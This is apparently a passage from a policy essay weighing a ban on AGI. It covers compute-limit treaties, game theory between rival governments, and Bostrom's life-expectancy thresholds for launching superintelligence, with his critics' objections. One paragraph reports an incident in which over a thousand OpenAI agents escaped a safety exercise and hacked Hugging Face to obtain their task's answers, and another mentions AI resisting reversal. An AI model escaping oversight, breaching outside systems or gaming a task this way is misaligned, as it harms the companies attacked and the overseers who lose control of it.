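Mass unemployment would be even easier to detect than superintelligence. One secret superintelligence might endanger everyone, but one secret AGI would not put a country's workers out of a job. At the lowest estimate of the brain's computing power, replacing 100 million workers would take 10²⁴ operations per second, or about a billion H100 chips. Even if AI needed only a hundredth of that compute, it would take 10 million chips, and companies would have to sell the service openly. The difficulty would be persuading a government to stop automation that it could easily see and was profiting from.

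### Why rival governments might agree

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped without enforcing a ban elsewhere, the next country might catch up within a couple of years. Each government therefore needs to know what the others will do.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would support a pause in AI development if he knew that other companies and countries would join it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in February that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on similar terms.

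Whether such promises can hold depends on what a government expects to gain by building AGI alone. The invented numbers below are the values one government places on each outcome when it fears that nobody could control the AI.

| | The other abstains | The other builds |
|---|---|---|
| This government abstains | 3 | 0 |
| This government builds | 2 | 1 |

If one government thinks the other will abstain with probability p, abstaining is worth 3p on average and building is worth 2p + (1 − p), so abstaining is better whenever p is more than one half. Good inspections can raise p above one half, and then neither side has a reason to cheat.

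Suppose researchers have learned to control AGI, so that building it alone is worth 4 instead of 2. Building is then worth 4p + (1 − p) on average, where p is the probability that the other side abstains. This always exceeds 3p, the average value of abstaining. Inspections could still detect cheating, but each government would want to cheat unless the others could punish it severely.

A lasting agreement to limit advanced AI would be weakest after alignment was solved, when only a lasting limit could prevent the intrinsic harms. Fear of losing control gives each government a selfish reason not to build the technology, but that fear would fade once alignment was solved. Governments would then be holding back mainly to protect jobs, freedom or a sense of purpose, and a country that broke the agreement would gain output and military power.

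Governments might still keep an agreement not to build AGI because they fear each other. Aguirre argues that no existing institution could develop AGI without inviting immediate attack, since rivals would feel threatened whether or not the builder controlled it. If governments believed this, the payoff from building alone would be much less than 4. But relying on the threat of war to preserve people's jobs would be dangerous.

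### Better algorithms and falling compute limits

Compute limits also become weaker as algorithms improve. If a certain ability takes C operations to train today, and the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, it drops to a limit of L after

t = ln(C/L) / ln(g)

years. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that g is about 3. An ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would then take 10²⁴, the treaty's limit, in a little over four years. The 16 chips that anyone could own without monitoring would need two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. After four more years of such progress, they could train an equally capable model in about nine days.

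In December 2026 Anthropic gave evidence that leading models already need less compute than outsiders had thought. Most of the Claude models it released that year took under 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Aguirre's limit of 10²⁷, which in March 2025 was higher than any model had used, would have allowed all of these. The treaty's limit of 10²⁴ is a hundred times lower than 10²⁶, so it would probably still have stopped them.

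Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, concluded that regulators should consider not only training compute but also what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that he said a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs could miss quite capable models, and that Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ since June. He added that relying on the higher threshold had left one serious incident outside regulation. In that incident, more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped from a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face to find the answers to their task.

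backslashN (2026) wrote in *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that the figures were really bad news for agreements that depend on verifying compute, because clusters too small to monitor might soon be dangerous. Another user replied that Anthropic's statement covers most of its models, not all, and that the largest may have used more. This is a fair correction, but it only changes when a fixed limit stops working.

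Auditing what companies do with their chips could supplement the limits. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies record every task their chips perform and publish the share that goes to making AI more capable. In their example, a slowdown would cut that share from 66 to 20 per cent. They think the basic method could not withstand deliberate cheating, but that extra measures could reduce the error to about 6 per cent. This might be accurate enough to verify a slowdown, but not a ban. If 6 per cent of a company's million H100s escaped the audit, those chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in under three weeks.

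The treaty would stop research that improves algorithms. Scher and colleagues warn that this would be much harder once AI could do a substantial part of the research itself, because governments would then have to control how people used existing models as well as how they trained new ones. According to McCandlish, AI has begun to take on more of this work, so a treaty signed now would probably need more intrusive monitoring than its drafters had hoped for in 2025. People might tolerate such monitoring for a few years during a pause, but a lasting limit would require governments to restrict a field of research and inspect computers for as long as they wanted to prevent AGI.

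## What not building it would cost

Even if governments could enforce a ban on AGI, the fifth step in the case for abstention requires the ban to do less harm than it prevents. The ban's greatest harm may be medical. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and a superintelligence might find cures for most of what kills them.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, weighs those deaths against the danger that a superintelligence would kill everyone. He thinks building one is more like heart surgery that may kill a patient who will otherwise die within months than like Russian roulette, the comparison other writers have made. In reply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, he points out that everyone also dies if nobody builds it.

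### The 97 per cent threshold

Bostrom's simplest model allows two choices, launching a superintelligence now or never. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. He assumes that a successful launch would bring medicine good enough to hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That risk is about 0.07 per cent, which implies an average of roughly 1,400 more years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

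(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below 97 per cent.

A more general version allows for changes in how good life is:

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ and m₁ are a person's yearly risk of death before and after the launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the value of a year of life before and after it. Suppose life stays as good as it is now but medicine adds only 20 years, so people have 60 years left instead of 40. Launching then raises life expectancy only if the risk that the launch itself kills them is below 33 per cent.

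In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI leads to everyone's death at about 50 per cent. In Bostrom's model, that risk is acceptable if survivors can expect 1,400 more years of life, but not if they can expect only 60. Two people who agree about the danger can therefore disagree about launching because they expect different gains from medicine.

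The 97 per cent figure also depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. Bostrom considers people who value each year 3 per cent less than the one before. For them, on his assumptions, a life without superintelligence is worth about 18 of today's years and a life with it about 33, so the threshold drops to 44 per cent. Many philosophers think it is a mistake to care less about something only because it comes later, but most people do so to some extent.

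### How a worse life changes the threshold

Intrinsic harms affect the formula through q₁. People who survived the launch might live for centuries without useful work, or under a power they could not control, and a year then might be worth less to them than a year today. Bostrom's tables cover only cases where life after the launch is at least as good as it is now. The last row below applies his formula to a case he does not calculate, in which a year after the launch is worth half as much as a year today.

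| Value of a year after the launch | Highest acceptable risk if people have 1,400 years left | Highest acceptable risk if people have 60 years left |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as much as now | 98.6% | 66.7% |
| The same as now | 97.1% | 33.3% |
| Half as much as now | 94.3% | Never worthwhile |

If years after the launch count for half, 1,400 of them are worth 700, which is still far more than 40. But 60 of them are worth only 30, so people would do better to keep the 40 they have, even if the launch were perfectly safe.

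If superintelligence brought very long lives, a year of life could lose 97 per cent of its value before a safe launch stopped being worthwhile. If it brought only 20 extra years, losing a third of that value would be enough to make the launch not worthwhile. Discounting later years also makes intrinsic harms matter more. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, 1,400 years at half value are worth about 16 of today's years, less than the 18 that people would have without a launch.

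"Half as good" is a harsh assumption if people lose only paid work and everyone's income is safe. Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. People seem unwilling to give up much life to improve the rest of it. However, the researchers asked about health, and someone might give up more to be free of a master.

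The formula also works only if life after the launch is worth living. A LessWrong commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objects that Bostrom leaves out outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI. Long lives would make such outcomes worse. If a launch risked 1,400 years as bad as life today is good, instead of extinction, the highest acceptable risk would fall from 97 per cent to about 49 per cent.

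### Waiting for safer systems

Bostrom also models delaying the launch, as a patient might postpone surgery until the surgeons improve. In his model, 2.5 per cent of people die during each year of waiting, while safety research makes the eventual launch less dangerous. The table gives some of the waiting times that maximise life expectancy if success brings a life expectancy of 1,400 years. The rates of risk reduction are relative, so at 10 per cent a year, a 50 per cent risk falls to 45 per cent after the first year.

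| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | No wait | 7 months |
| 20% | No wait | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | No wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

Waiting achieves little if safety improves very slowly, and a short wait is enough if it improves very fast. In a more detailed model, Bostrom assumes that safety research goes fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can test the real system. He often finds it best to build AGI quickly, then pause for a few months or years before releasing it.

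The basic model probably overstates the harm of waiting. A yearly risk of 2.5 per cent would mean 200 million deaths a year among 8 billion people, more than three times the actual number. Most people with 40 years left are unlikely to die in the next five. At today's death rate of about 0.8 per cent a year, the eight-month wait in the table becomes about eleven years, or somewhat less allowing for the ageing of today's population.

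Waiting for safety research also does nothing about intrinsic harms. It lowers x, the risk of extinction, but does not change q₁. A delay could raise q₁ only if people used the time for something else, such as spreading the ownership of AI.

### What people want besides years of life

Bostrom says that his calculation counts only people alive today and does not by itself support any particular policy. A LessWrong reader pointed out that, for existing people's life expectancy, a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies is equivalent to killing 97 per cent of them for certain so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. The reader finds the second deal horrible, and thinks the first is worse because it would probably leave no future generations. Bostrom answered that his simple model shows when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable. He added that killing people by lottery might be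 morally different from allowing technology to progress.

The same reader recalculated the best waiting times for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. If the initial risk is 20 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, the best wait grows from eight months to eleven years. The longer wait lowers life expectancy from 1,120 to 1,008 years and the risk of extinction at launch from about 19 to 6 per cent. Even a modest concern for future people therefore greatly weakens the case for hurrying, though not the case for launching eventually.

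Jan Kulveit objected in the same discussion that existing people want things the calculation omits. They want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and some want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom agreed that people have these wishes, but noted that concern for their children favours waiting while concern for their elderly parents favours speed. He added that AI might explain the world to people better than anyone does now.

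The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, is much harsher, although he counts Bostrom among the biggest influences on his views about AI. He thinks most ordinary people would not accept even a 1 per cent risk of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. He would require consent from a solid majority of the world's population before anyone built a superintelligence, and is shocked that Bostrom does not mention consent. He also accuses Bostrom of setting up a "motte-and-bailey", in which someone makes the bold claim that we should hurry and, when challenged, retreats to the modest claim that hurrying follows from one narrow point of view. Kulveit predicted that people would use Bostrom's paper this way, and Bostrom conceded this was plausible.

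Häggström's point about consent weakens the surgery comparison, because a heart patient risks only his own life, whereas a launch would risk everyone's. But a majority that refused would also be deciding for people who are dying now and would take the chance.

### Who would get the extra years

Averages can hide who benefits. One LessWrong reader imagines that only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires get the new medicine. If each of them gained 1,360 years, average life expectancy would rise by about four and a half hours, which would justify almost no risk. If a tenth of humanity got the medicine, the average would rise to 176 years, which would justify a risk of up to 77 per cent, even though the other nine-tenths would be risking their lives for no benefit.

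Interests would also differ if everyone got the same treatment. If it added 20 years, a woman with 5 years left would have 25, so her life expectancy would rise at any risk below 80 per cent. Her great-grandson, with 70 years left, would have 90, so his would rise only at a risk below about 22 per cent. Bostrom recognises this conflict. He argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. That holds only if the treatments reach them, and poor people in countries that own no AI would have no guarantee of getting them.

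The same problem affects the economic benefits. If AGI doubled world output, each year without it would cost about $120 trillion. But the studies of cash payments and lottery winners suggest that extra money does little for the wellbeing of people who already have enough. It would matter far more to a family that cannot afford clean water, but the world could already afford to help such families and mostly doesn't. AGI would make that help cheaper but wouldn't guarantee it, so the poorest people's loss from not building it could be much smaller than the loss of output.

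### How much narrower AI could provide

Medicine could still advance if people refused to build AGI. Another comment on LessWrong calls the choice between superintelligence and nothing a false dichotomy, since people could get very ambitious benefits from AI without superintelligence's autonomy and generality. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, won two of its developers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Biologists worldwide use it, though it cannot run a company or take over the work of a claims department.

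Better alternatives weaken the case for taking the risk. If ordinary research and specialised AI could provide half of the extra years, people would live another 720 years without a superintelligence, and the risk threshold in Bostrom's formula would fall from 97 to 49 per cent. If a year under superintelligence were also worth only half as much as a year without it, its 1,400 years would count as 700, so launching it would not be worthwhile even at no risk. Intrinsic harms that hardly mattered in the simple model can decide the question once people have a good alternative.

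Bostrom accepts that effective treatments for ageing would justify a much longer wait for AGI. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 per cent within five years, a 50-year delay would lead to fewer deaths than a ten-year delay would today. But he does not estimate how likely such a slowdown is without AGI, and a reader called this a serious gap in a paper that models so much else in detail. Bostrom replied that progress in longevity medicine has been slow, though AI short of superintelligence might speed it up.

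General systems have an advantage here. Curing a disease involves reading thousands of papers, guessing at a cause, running experiments and organising trials. AlphaFold speeds up one part and people do the rest, so they limit the total gain, as the human drivers do in the invented economy of designers and deliveries. A general system could do all of it. Bostrom also hopes that a superintelligence would help governments avoid wars and defend against engineered diseases, tasks that require judgement about many subjects at once.

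But some delays come from the patients' bodies. Bostrom himself doubts that systems just short of AGI would quickly reduce deaths, because new treatments have to pass long clinical trials and then reach people across the world. Part of this delay would remain even with a superintelligence, because nobody can be sure that a drug adds fifty years to people's lives until many years have passed. The more trials limit progress, the smaller a superintelligence's advantage over specialised tools.

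Specialised tools are also dangerous, since a program that designs medicines may also help someone design a disease. But building only specialised tools would offer more to a worker worried about her job than banning only superintelligence. That ban might give up the largest medical gains and still allow human-level AGI, which would be enough to replace her.

### Which mistakes people could correct

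Waiting leaves the option of building AGI later, whereas building it may be irreversible, because the AI resists or because people have lost the skills and leverage they would need to go back. This is a good reason to wait when in doubt. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, argues that stopping AI too little would be far worse than stopping it too much. She compares worrying about stopping too much to being on fire and objecting to putting out the flames in case you can never get warm again. Her reason is that people are unlikely to abandon a very valuable technology for good.

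The opposite worry is that a pause would end the investment that drives progress. In the LessWrong post *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) predicts that only the gradual improvement of chips would then remain, and that superintelligence might never arrive. Bostrom suggests that a delay could also become permanent because leaders who are neither very old nor very ill might always prefer to wait a few more decades, like a swimmer who dreads cold water and keeps putting off the plunge. He expects competition to prevent this unless a single power or international body controlled the timing.

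A ban would probably not last forever, as Grace says, but it could outlast many people now alive. At the present rate, about 1.9 billion people would die during a thirty-year ban, and their deaths would be as final as any that AI caused. Some readers propose cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope that later medicine can revive them. Bostrom thinks there is some chance that existing methods preserve people well enough, but hardly anyone uses them.

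Whether the ability to change course later outweighs those deaths depends heavily on how much future generations count. Suppose a launch is equally likely to kill everyone or to give everyone 1,400 years of life, and a ten-year study would reveal which. In Bostrom's basic model, 22 per cent of people would die during the study. Launching now gives an average of 700 years of life per person. Waiting, and launching only if the study shows it is safe, gives about 570. Counting only people alive today, the study isn't worth the delay, because each of them would lose only 40 years to extinction. If extinction also counts as the loss of everyone who might have lived later, the study is clearly worthwhile.

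Delay is much more valuable if researchers can remove the danger rather than just measure it. If ten years of work made the launch safe, the average would be about 1,100 years, so waiting would be right even for people who care only about those now living.

### Dangers that a ban would create

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, wants governments to prepare ways of stopping AI before they know whether they will need them. He thinks a wiser and better-coordinated civilisation would probably restrain AI a good deal, even though this would delay its benefits. In his view, people who admit that humanity might need to slow down to survive, but oppose any restraint, are planning to die if that need arises. But he worries that an international agreement would concentrate power, and that badly designed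 restraint would give authoritarian governments an advantage.

Bostrom describes a dilemma about enforcement. A strict worldwide ban would leave nowhere to continue development, so it could become permanent, and the authority that enforced it might become totalitarian. Under a loose ban, development would continue in secret or in the least cooperative countries. An exemption for national security would move the work into the armed forces, where the public would see less of it. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the ban, lifting it could bring a sudden jump in AI capability that nobody was ready for.

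A lasting ban would need more intrusive inspections than a pause of a few years, because better algorithms would make ever smaller computers dangerous. A government could use these inspection powers against journalists or the opposition.

Whether a ban would leave AI development to reckless developers would depend on how dangerous governments thought the technology was. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states, one ahead in AI and one behind. Each prefers a mutual pause if it rates the harm of losing control of a superintelligence above its own threshold. If both do, neither gains by racing. If the state behind does not, it may use the leader's pause to overtake it. Two states that expect a race to end in ruin may still race if each fears the other's victory more.

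If only some countries abstained, they would give up income, and perhaps medical advances, for a time and might still be at the mercy of another country's superintelligence. Abstaining would do more to protect their workers, because a country can keep AGI out of its own schools and hospitals even if its neighbours don't. It would, however, grow poorer relative to them.
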